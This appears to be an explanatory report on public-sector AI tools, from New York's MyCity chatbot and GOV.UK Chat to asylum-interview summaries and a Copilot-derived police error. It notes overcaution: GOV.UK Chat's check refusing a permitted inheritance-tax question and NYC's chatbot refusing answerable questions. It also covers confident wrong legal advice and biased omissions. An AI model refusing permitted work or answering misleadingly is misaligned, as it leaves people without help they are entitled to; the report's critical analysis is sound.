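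Writing all the rules into the model's instructions probably wouldn't have worked. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, estimate that the chatbot was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules. They cite an earlier test in which models followed over 90% of instructions when given one, but under 60% when given six. They propose using a second model to check each answer against a long list of yes-or-no questions, and it can check 1,000 of them in under two seconds. It could have caught the tips answer, but only if someone had already put the tips rule on the list.

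### Disclaimers and refusals

Before the story broke, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, told a panel that government must not lose people's trust "even one time". After it broke, Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. He argued that any new technology has to go into real use "to iron out the kinks", according to a report in Lincoln Daily News. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible".

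Adams was right that real users ask questions no tester would think of, but whether a boss can take workers' tips is one of the first things a tester should have asked. A business owner who gets a wrong answer can end up breaking the law.

The city also rewrote the warnings on the chatbot's page, which had always included a note that the chatbot might produce incorrect content. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* describes a more prominent notice that told visitors to double-check answers using the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

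Such notices were little help to users, whatever their effect on the city's legal responsibility. The chatbot often gave no links, and the link under its answer about tips led to a page that didn't settle the question.

When Quartz repeated two of the questions, the chatbot answered the one about vouchers correctly but still got the one about tips wrong. Staff may have been fixing errors one at a time as reporters found them. The correct answer could also have been luck, because the chatbot often gave different answers to the same question.

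The city then seems to have narrowed what the chatbot would answer. The city eventually told visitors to ask only about New York City government and required them to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. This probably prevented some bad advice, but by 2025 the chatbot was also refusing questions it should have answered.

### What the auditors found

New York City's comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, examined the whole MyCity portal and published an *Audit Report* on it on 30 December 2025. By then, the chatbot also covered 311, the city's general enquiry service.

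When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, but it worked when they changed the phrase to "5 year old kid". The auditors worried that this sensitivity to wording would disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. The technology office's staff had looked at 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had left 23 unanswered, including who the mayor was.

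The office maintained that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts the system recorded, which was smaller than the number of questions people asked. For example, if people ask 100 questions, the system records 90 of them, and staff judge 87 answers accurate, the score is 97% by the office's method and 87% by the auditors'. When the auditors divided by all the questions, they got an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Both calculations rely on the office's staff to judge which answers were accurate.

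The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback and the office about 2%, apparently because they divided the same 50 ratings by different totals. Neither figure measures quality well. Annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating, and the office's figure is accurate only if everyone who didn't leave one was satisfied.

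Even 95% accuracy would mean about 110 wrong answers to 2,200 questions. Average accuracy also counts a wrong trash collection day the same as advice to lock out a tenant.

The office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023 as evidence of testing, but the auditors couldn't tell from it whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The office's weekly reports for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some.

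The auditors made seven recommendations, and the office rejected all of them.

| Recommendation | The technology office's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Review whether to continue, change or end MyCity | It would welcome a review, but the auditors had judged a long-term project too early |
| Write a detailed plan with costs and dates | It planned in short cycles and saw no sense in fixing an end point |
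| Set up a dedicated project management team | MyCity already had at least 15 project management roles |
| Hold contractors to what they agreed to deliver | It already did, and contracts allowed it to drop or replace items |
| Warn parents whose childcare applications look ineligible | Only social services agencies can decide eligibility, and the rules have exceptions |
| Meet the city's standards for website speed | The slow pages were complex ones, which have a looser standard |
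| Probe the chatbot for flaws with structured tests | It already did, and reviewed answers every week |

The office's defense of its planning was reasonable, since many software teams work in short cycles. Its complaint that the auditors relied on isolated examples of bad answers was also fair, because such examples can't establish how often the chatbot failed. Its reply on testing was weaker. If it already ran structured tests, it had no obvious reason to reject the recommendation, and a one-page summary from two years earlier is poor evidence that it ran them well.

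The city's weak checks extended beyond the chatbot. City & State (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the city had only partly carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations on AI. Some of its risk assessments were still voluntary.

### Two very different bills

The chatbot accounts for well under 1% of the MyCity money the auditors were worried about. Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, put its cost at around half a million dollars, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) cites reports that its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000 to build. The city had spent more than $100 million on the whole MyCity portal by October 2025, and the technology office wanted another $81 million.

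Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and suggested cutting it to help close a $12 billion budget gap, though he admitted the saving would barely help. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026 and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

### The model's mistakes and the managers'

The false "therefore" and the answers that changed with word order were failures of the model. Managers were responsible for promising trusted information before they had good evidence of accuracy, and for leaving the chatbot online after they knew it was misstating the law. They could also have chosen a safer design. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that his city's chatbots used closely curated content and no language model. Such a chatbot can't generate a new rule, though it can still match a question to the wrong answer.

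Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had a different problem with its careers chatbot, the Berufsinfomat. The chatbot combines ChatGPT with the service's own information on jobs and training, according to *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers* (Previdelli, 2024). The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that users complained it suggested science courses to men and humanities to women.

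The bias came from the model, but testers could have found it by submitting the same request many times, changing only the person's sex. Checking individual answers against official sources wouldn't reveal it, because a humanities course can be a sensible suggestion for any one woman. The OECD's *Berufsinfomat* records that the service kept the chatbot and made changes to reduce the bias. The service also warns users that answers may be wrong.

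Alaska's courts found their chatbot's mistakes before they released it. The Alaska Virtual Assistant helps people with probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property, and it answers from the court's own documents. Perlo (2026) reports in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* that hallucinations and unexpected results delayed the project. A consultant on the project told NBC News that a planned three months had become more than 15 because of the work needed "to get it right". Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, wanted the chatbot to be 100% accurate and found that "really difficult with this technology". The courts released it in January 2026, a few weeks before New York took its chatbot down.

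## How accurate is GOV.UK Chat, and is it better than a human adviser?

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for the public, gives a fully accurate answer about nine times in ten, according to the team that built it. It doesn't answer about one in eight questions within its scope. A minister has called it much more accurate than people. That may be true for general questions, but the published figures for the chatbot and for helpline staff come from different questions, marked to different standards.

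The Government Digital Service built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and launched the chatbot in May 2026, after pilots with more than 10,000 people. The agency was more cautious than New York City, where reporters, rather than the city, discovered that the city's chatbot was giving illegal advice.

### What happens to a question

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tested the chatbot in May 2026 for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). One tester asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their "heating payment". This is officially called the winter fuel payment, and people with a total taxable income above £35,000 have to repay it. Like many real questions, this one uses the wrong name and leaves out an important detail, whether the person has any other income.

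The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the system in *GOV.UK Chat*, its public record of the version tested in 2025. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a post by the Government Digital Service, adds detail. A question goes through six steps:

1. Software rejects the question if it contains anything that looks like a phone number, email address or card number. A separate filter blocks inappropriate requests.
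2. A language model decides what kind of message it is, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer. It can ask the user to clarify.
3. The system searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, cut at their headings into some 700,000 passages, for text close in meaning to the question. This is how "heating payment" can lead to a page about the winter fuel payment. It then moves the more current and relevant types of document up the list.
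4. Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, drafts an answer. Its instructions are to use only the guidance it receives, and to give a partial answer if the guidance doesn't cover everything.
5. A language model checks the draft for advice, tone and quality. If the draft fails, the user never sees it.
6. The user gets the answer, links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

The check in step 5 can block useful answers. A writer for Which?, a consumer organisation, asked three times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot refused the first two times. The third time, it replied that the response didn't meet its content guidelines, which suggests that the model had written an answer and the check had rejected it.

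The winter fuel question has the opposite problem, because nothing in it looks unsafe. The chatbot will collect details of other income only if a model flags them as relevant and prompts the user for them.

### Which changes improved the answers?

The Government Digital Service says its new instructions to the model significantly improved accuracy and completeness. The instructions tell the model to work through a question in stages before answering, and give it each passage in a fixed format with the page description and headings. The team also improved the search. The current system retrieves passages, while the 2023 prototype handled whole pages and sometimes couldn't answer because a page was too long. Asking users clarifying questions helped with vague requests that had previously got no answer.

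Better models helped too. The prototype used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the 2024 pilot used GPT-4o, and the 2025 pilot used Claude. The team tested its changes against sets of questions with reference answers, so it may know roughly how much each change contributed, but it has published only the overall improvement. The breakdown would help other governments judge how much work they face. If the newer models produced most of the improvement, a country could get similar results quickly, but if it came from two years of work on search and instructions, the country would have to repeat much of that work.

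### From prototype to launch

The table shows the tests in order. The details come from three Government Digital Service posts: *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) and *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| Test | Scale | Survey replies | Found it useful | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2023 | 1,000 people invited | 157 | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% |
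| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions | 576 | Not given | Not given |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 users, 2,670 questions | 45 | 73% | 64% |

The prototype's answers weren't accurate enough for a government website, and a few contained hallucinations, mostly when the questions were ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the warnings about mistakes because they trusted anything on GOV.UK.

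The web pilot mostly tested questions about running a business, because the team linked to the chatbot from selected business pages. Staff marked 1,084 answers, and 99 people did timed tasks. The app pilot covered government guidance in general, but all its users had iPhones, because the team gave them access through Apple's system for testing unreleased apps. Staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

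The satisfaction figures from the app pilot are weak evidence. They match 33 and 29 people out of 45, and with so few replies the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, even if the people who replied were typical. The figures are also almost the same as in 2023, although the answers had become more accurate. Users who can't spot a wrong answer may be as satisfied with it as with a right one.

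In the app pilot, answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The Government Digital Service says this still saves people time, and some users said the chatbot had saved them a phone call. According to DSIT's record, using the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but "comparable to using GOV.UK Search", so people who would otherwise have used the search box may save little time. When the team simulated faster answers, satisfaction rose. Showing each answer as the model writes it would help, but the team would first have to redesign some of its safety checks.

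The chatbot became available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The post reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. The app had 563,000 registered users in launch week (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot by then.

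In August, the Government Digital Service still called the chatbot experimental. Its post *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) says the next improvement will help people ask their first question, but gives no new figures for use or accuracy. It also says users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected, which is good if they keep checking the answers.

### What does 90% accurate mean?

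GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools, including language models, mark the answers. The Government Digital Service doesn't say how many of the answers behind the 90% were marked by people. This affects how far to trust the score, because an automated marker can miss the same things as the model that wrote the answer.

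Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the failures are partial answers, partly because of the system's design. If the relevant rule is on one page and its exception is on another, the search may find only the rule. The team also decided that a partial answer was better than none.

Some partial answers are still useful. Which? asked about tax on rental income, and the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with high expenses could lose money by not knowing that, but would still know when to register.

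The answer rate, the share of questions within the chatbot's scope that it answers at all, is 88%. If the accuracy score and the answer rate apply to the same questions, the share that get a fully accurate answer is:

0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79

Out of 100 questions, 79 would get a fully accurate answer, about nine would get an answer with something wrong or missing, and 12 would get none. This assumes that the 90% accuracy rate is a share of the answers given and that both rates describe the same mix of questions. The Government Digital Service hasn't confirmed either assumption. People who get a faulty answer may not know they have to look elsewhere, unlike those who get no answer.

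The two rates also need to be read together because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by refusing hard questions. Suppose it would get 80 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it declines 12, nine of which it would have got wrong, it gets 77 of the remaining 88 right. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but three fewer people get a correct answer.

The Government Digital Service also says the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on government questions, but it gives no figures for those assistants. A public test described in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) could be used to check this. The researchers put questions based on GOV.UK pages to 11 general models, which varied a lot in accuracy and rarely declined to answer. They didn't test GOV.UK Chat, which would have an advantage on their 22,066 questions because a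 language model wrote both the questions and the expected answers from the kind of pages the chatbot searches.

### A confident first line

The chatbot's answer to LITRG's winter fuel question began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right for someone whose only income is a £33,000 pension, but someone who also receives £3,000 in rent has a total income of £36,000 and would have to give the payment back. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking whether income was over the threshold and linked to the correct guidance.

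A caveat that comes after a clear "no" is easy to miss. The person got their answer in the first line, so they have little reason to read on. If they do, they may dismiss the caveat as routine, since the chatbot attaches a reminder to check to every answer. A safer answer would start with the condition: "Only if your total taxable income is over £35,000. Do you have any income besides your pension?"

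This kind of answer is also hard to mark. Every statement after the first line may be correct, and the answer includes the condition that matters, so an assessor checking it against the guidance could reasonably pass it. But an assessor who considered what a pensioner would do after reading it would probably fail it.

LITRG also found a plain error. It asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, which people pay on the increase in value of things they own. The chatbot said no, but the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who bought a second home for £150,000 and gave it away when it was worth £250,000 would have a gain of £100,000 to report, even though they received no money. They would still owe the tax if they had relied on the chatbot's answer.

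The chatbot did well on another of LITRG's questions, which asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest has to fill in a tax return. It gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, said that other circumstances could still require a return, and explained how the government collects the tax when no return is needed.

Overall, LITRG thought the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but cautioned that it had asked far fewer questions than the official testers, and only about tax, so its results can't disprove the official score. Tax may be harder than other topics because so many of its rules depend on a person's other income. Lower accuracy on tax would still be a problem, since tax is one of the three subjects people ask about most.

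The Times reported a similar case at the launch, in which someone earning £99,000 asked whether a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, the chatbot replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Parents lose the benefit when their expected adjusted net income, which can differ from their salary, goes over £100,000. The rise would take this parent's salary to exactly £100,000, so they could still be eligible, but a few pounds of taxable savings interest could put them over the limit.

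Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told The Times that the chatbot's tax answers were misleading. DSIT disputed this and said it had responded appropriately to his questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. They may disagree partly about what an answer is for. Leaving out a threshold that the person hasn't crossed is a minor fault if the chatbot's job is to restate guidance, but a serious one if people use the answer to decide whether to accept a pay rise.

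### Is it more accurate than a helpline?

Public Sector Network reports that before the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". To test that claim directly, we would need to know how often UK helpline staff give wrong answers to the same kinds of question.

*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, measured how often staff on the tax agency's helplines gave accurate answers. Auditors called the helplines 167 times between February and May 2025 and asked general questions about tax and benefits. They also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public, some of which were about the caller's own account. The table shows the results.

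| Subject | General questions from auditors | General questions from the public | Questions about the caller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

If the first column is typical of helplines, Murray was right by a wide margin. The gap is even larger for complete answers, which are closer to the UK standard. Staff gave the auditors complete answers to only 17% of questions on individual taxes, 33% on benefits and 31% on business taxes.

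However, the same agency's staff scored from 17% to 93% on individual taxes, depending on what people asked. The auditors' questions were all about tax and benefit rules, while a general question from the public might only be about which office to contact. The middle column is rough because very few of the recorded calls were general. Judging by the percentages, there were about eight, nine and ten for the three subjects.

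General questions made up about 20% of the calls that staff answered. If the share was the same for calls about individual taxes, staff were accurate on about 84% of those calls overall (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 93%). That is not far below GOV.UK Chat's 90%, and most of those calls were about personal accounts, which GOV.UK Chat can't access. The UK government's launch statement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, says the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, which would leave at least half for staff.

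The Canadian auditors also asked Charlie, the tax agency's own chatbot, and publicly available AI tools six questions. Charlie got two right and the public tools got five. Charlie followed fixed rules and didn't generate its own text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its score doesn't indicate how accurate GOV.UK Chat would be.

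Karen Hogan, the auditor general, told a parliamentary committee that Charlie's 33% accuracy was better than callers with general questions could expect (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*). This is true only for questions about individual taxes. The six test questions included two on each subject, and at the accuracy rates the auditors found, staff would have got about two and a half right, slightly more than Charlie. The public tools got five right, but with only six questions, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

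The Canadian audit makes Murray's claim plausible for general questions about rules, because it shows that trained staff can answer them very badly. It doesn't show how well UK staff would answer them, and it gives no reason to think a chatbot could replace staff on questions about someone's own case.

### What would a fair comparison need?

To compare the chatbot with helpline staff, researchers would have to ask both the same random sample of real questions from the public. Markers would score all the answers by one standard, without knowing which came from the chatbot. They would count refusals and transferred calls as well as wrong answers, and record how much harm each mistake could do. The researchers would need about 200 questions for each side to have a good chance of telling 90% accuracy from 80%.

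The testers would also need full backgrounds, because a good adviser asks questions. Suppose a tester plays a pensioner who has a £33,000 pension and £3,000 in rental income, but mentions the rental income only if asked. An adviser or chatbot that asks about other income will get the answer right. If the researchers gave the adviser and the chatbot only the original written question, they would miss one of the main advantages a human adviser can have.

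A comparison with human advisers should also include waiting times. Canadian callers who chose to speak to someone waited 31 minutes on average in 2024–25, and only about 10 million of the 32 million calls reached a member of staff. Someone who can't get through may have to choose between guessing and using a chatbot that is right nine times in ten.

The comparison should also include advisers who use a chatbot, since they might do better than either alone. In the US, Nava, a company that builds public services, tested this in a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, who help people claim benefits. The caseworkers answered made-up client questions, based on real cases, with the help of AI-generated responses. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. Gosciak, Giannella and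 colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *LLMs in social services*, with 770 benefit questions that other researchers could adapt to compare advisers and chatbots directly.

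## What happened when model output fed decisions about people and money?

The most serious errors came from models that nobody had tested for the job, used by people who passed on the output without checking it properly. A court received a false account of a child's safety, a police force cited a football match that never took place, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs got a list of contracts to cancel from software that had processed only their opening pages. Planned trials also found many errors, but in the best documented one, specialists removed the faulty summaries before any decision-maker saw them, so its results are probably better than ordinary use would produce.

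### Summarising an asylum interview

When someone claims asylum in the UK, an official interviews them about why they fear going home. A decision-maker then works from the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tried out two tools between May and December 2024, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One summarises the transcript. The other is a search assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in each country. Both run on GPT-4o, according to documents obtained by campaigners and described in Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

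| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with / without | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved was a 32% reduction, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. This is better evidence than most office assistant trials produced, because it covers a single task and has a comparison group. But staff logged their own times, the Home Office chose offices based on their availability, and very few people worked without summaries.

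Technical specialists checked all the summaries before decision-makers saw any of them, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. If the 334 logged cases are the ones that passed, about 33 others failed. The reported saving of 23 minutes doesn't appear to include the specialists' time. Comparing a summary properly with 50 pages of transcript could easily take longer than that, in which case the Home Office as a whole saved no time on that task during the pilot.

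Home Office assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and found a similar share of sound ones in both. They blamed none of the unsound decisions on the tool. Because a specialist had already checked the summaries, this shows at most that checked summaries did no obvious harm. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed, and the pilot was too small to settle the matter anyway. If 5% of decisions are normally unsound and the tool doubled that to 10%, the assessors would have had less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even if they had reviewed all 429 logged cases.

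About six of the 26 users who answered the survey weren't fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result.

Missing references make mistakes harder to catch, too. An applicant might say on page 12 that the police came to his house in March, and on page 38 that they came back in May, after he had fled. If the summary mentions only the May visit, he will seem to have still been at home two months after he says he left. A decision-maker who trusts the summary may think he is lying, and would have to search the whole transcript to find the mistake.

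The Home Office responds to such worries by saying that an official always decides. The minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament, said that decision-makers can't use the summarising tool to decide a claim, because it is only an aid. The software can't grant or refuse asylum, but it can influence the person who does. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law news service, both tools write new text for the decision-maker to consider instead of just indexing what is already there. The staff interviewed in the pilot said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but people often can't tell what has influenced them.

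Campaigners have focused on the 9% error rate. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, told Computing (*Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*) that the rollout should stop until the government explained how it would deal with errors this common. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summaries are more likely to misinterpret people whose first language isn't English, who include most asylum seekers. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test every group.

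The search assistant went to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summarising tool followed in April 2026. Illingworth reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. A random sample of that size would contain about 18 failures if the true rate were 9%, so chance alone can't explain the difference. The reviewers may have marked more strictly than in the pilot, or checked harder cases. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form or its sampling results, so it is impossible to tell whether the tool got worse.

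### Who may work with children?

A newer British tool does link every point in its summaries to the document it came from. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people banned from working with children or vulnerable adults, published a record of the tool in October 2026. Employers must refer staff they believe may pose a risk, and caseworkers make a first decision about which referrals to pursue. The tool attaches a model-written summary to each referral that arrives online.

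*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the service handling these referrals tested the AI tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. Around 16 caseworkers now use it on some 1,200 cases a month. The service has published no accuracy figure. Even a perfect result on the 140 real cases would not rule out a 2% failure rate, or about 25 failures a month.

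The service says caseworkers must still review the evidence and make every decision. It also runs automated checks for statements that the retrieved passages don't support. As Illingworth points out, those checks can't catch an omission, so if the summary misses the page that describes an assault, the caseworker may close the referral.

### False entries in care records

Social workers increasingly use AI to write up their conversations with the people they look after. The campaigning charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute interviewed 39 people across 17 councils.

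Interviewees described false details and "gibberish" in records, including false warnings that someone had talked of suicide. Such a warning could stay in a person's file for years, and a new social worker who read it would have no reason to doubt it. Interviews can show that these errors happen, but not how often.

The output of note-taking tools is harder to check than the asylum summaries. An asylum decision-maker can check a summary against the transcript, whereas a social worker's note may be the only lasting record of a home visit. Unless the council keeps the audio, the social worker has to check the note against her own memory, which fades the longer she waits.

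Staff generally liked the tools, saying they saved time, improved work-life balance and helped them build relationships with people, presumably because staff could listen instead of typing. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) summarises these benefits and the institute's warning of a "great risk" that inaccurate information would enter care records. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), an article about the institute's study, Imogen Parker says that social workers are fully responsible for what the tools write, but that the time they spend checking it varies hugely.

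The institute called councils' approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch". Nine months later the Department for Education issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance written jointly with the health department and aimed mainly at councils. By then, dozens of councils had adopted the tools.

### The same notes with the gender swapped

A summary can also mislead when every statement in it is true, by making one person's needs sound milder than another's. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models do this to women, using notes that social workers in a London council wrote about older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. It applied a standard called counterfactual fairness, which treats a model as fair to someone if its output would be the same had only their gender been different.

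The experiment had four steps:

1. Rickman selected notes of 200 to 500 words and removed any that wouldn't make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He also removed notes about domestic violence.
2. He used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each note with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. That left 617 pairs.
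3. Four models summarised both versions, each at six different length limits. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and two older models served as benchmarks.
4. He compared the tone of the summaries and counted the words they used.

The total was 617 × 2 × 4 × 6, or 29,616 summaries. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reported 29,616 pairs, twice the actual number of pairs.

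Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma showed many.

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" is there because Gemma often began summaries about women with a phrase like "The text describes", but began those about men by describing the person directly. This may explain part of the gap in health terms, because the shortest summaries were limited to 50 tokens, or fewer than 40 words, and an opening like that leaves less room for a diagnosis.

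The gap is small on average: across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each gender, men got about one extra physical health term in every five or six. The individual examples are much more worrying. One man's summary described a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the summary of an otherwise identical note about a woman described only her "current situation and her healthcare needs". Another summary described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but the woman's version described her as independent "despite her limitations".

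A single pair of summaries proves little, because these models give somewhat different answers each time they run, and two summaries of the same man might differ almost as much. Rickman relies on the totals instead, and he got similar results with about 400 invented notes. He also searched for 54 medical terms that a summary might have made up and found only 18 instances in 29,616 summaries. The problem therefore came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

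The study measured the wording of summaries, and no social worker used them to decide anyone's care. Rickman accepts that meeting the person should correct some false impressions but thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct them all. It is also unclear which models councils use. Google responded that Gemma had since reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. Newer versions may well be fairer, but a council can't assume so, and Rickman has published his code so that anyone with care records can check. Llama 3's result shows that the bias is avoidable, at least by his measures, so a council could test several models and choose a less biased one.

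### A doll in a court report

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court needed an assessment of the risks at home. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes the case.

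The report stated that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. Later it listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". Nobody can see what the worker typed into ChatGPT. One plausible explanation is that the worker asked for a passage about the parents' strengths and the model wrote one from whatever was in the notes, much as New York's chatbot wrote a justification for taking workers' tips.

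The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the department read it before another hearing, noticed the strange language and weak risk assessment, and suspected ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, replaced it and told the family and the regulator. The error didn't change what happened to the child, who was already out of the parents' care under an interim order.

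The manager needed no special knowledge of AI to catch this. The report contained both descriptions of the doll, so anyone who read all of it carefully could have seen the contradiction.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering personal information. The regulator concluded that the worker probably had entered it, partly because names appeared throughout the passages that looked machine-written and colleagues had seen the worker type in clients' names. That information had gone to OpenAI, outside the department's control.

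It is much less certain how far the practice had spread. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, about one in eight. These signs included American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions. Some people write that way without ChatGPT, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor work. The reviewers judged that none of the other cases distorted the risk to a child as badly as the report with the doll.

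Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13% of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in six months. The chief information officer asked them for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied.

The regulator found that the department had no rules, staff training or technical blocks aimed at ChatGPT and similar tools when the worker wrote the report. The department had briefed managers and relied on general policies about technology and privacy. The regulator ordered it to ban child protection staff from using these tools, including Copilot, and to keep technical blocks in place until 5 November 2026. The department could apply to change the order if the technology or its own safeguards improved.

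The department accepted that it had breached two privacy principles and promised to comply. It also called the case an "isolated incident" and said the investigation hadn't found that staff used AI to generate content for sensitive work. The regulator replied that it had found AI-generated content in a report to a court about a child's safety.

### A football match that never happened

In October 2025 the authorities in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, a London club, that had never taken place.

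Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first told MPs that the mistake had come from a Google search and that his force didn't use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to parliament's Home Affairs Committee to apologise and say that the mistake had come from Microsoft Copilot. He said he had believed his earlier answer when he gave it. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

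The chief inspector of constabulary, who reviews police forces in England and Wales, found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence besides the hallucination. The inspector blamed confirmation bias, meaning that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. An officer with an open mind might have looked up the one false item that Copilot supplied, but the force would quite possibly have recommended the ban without it.

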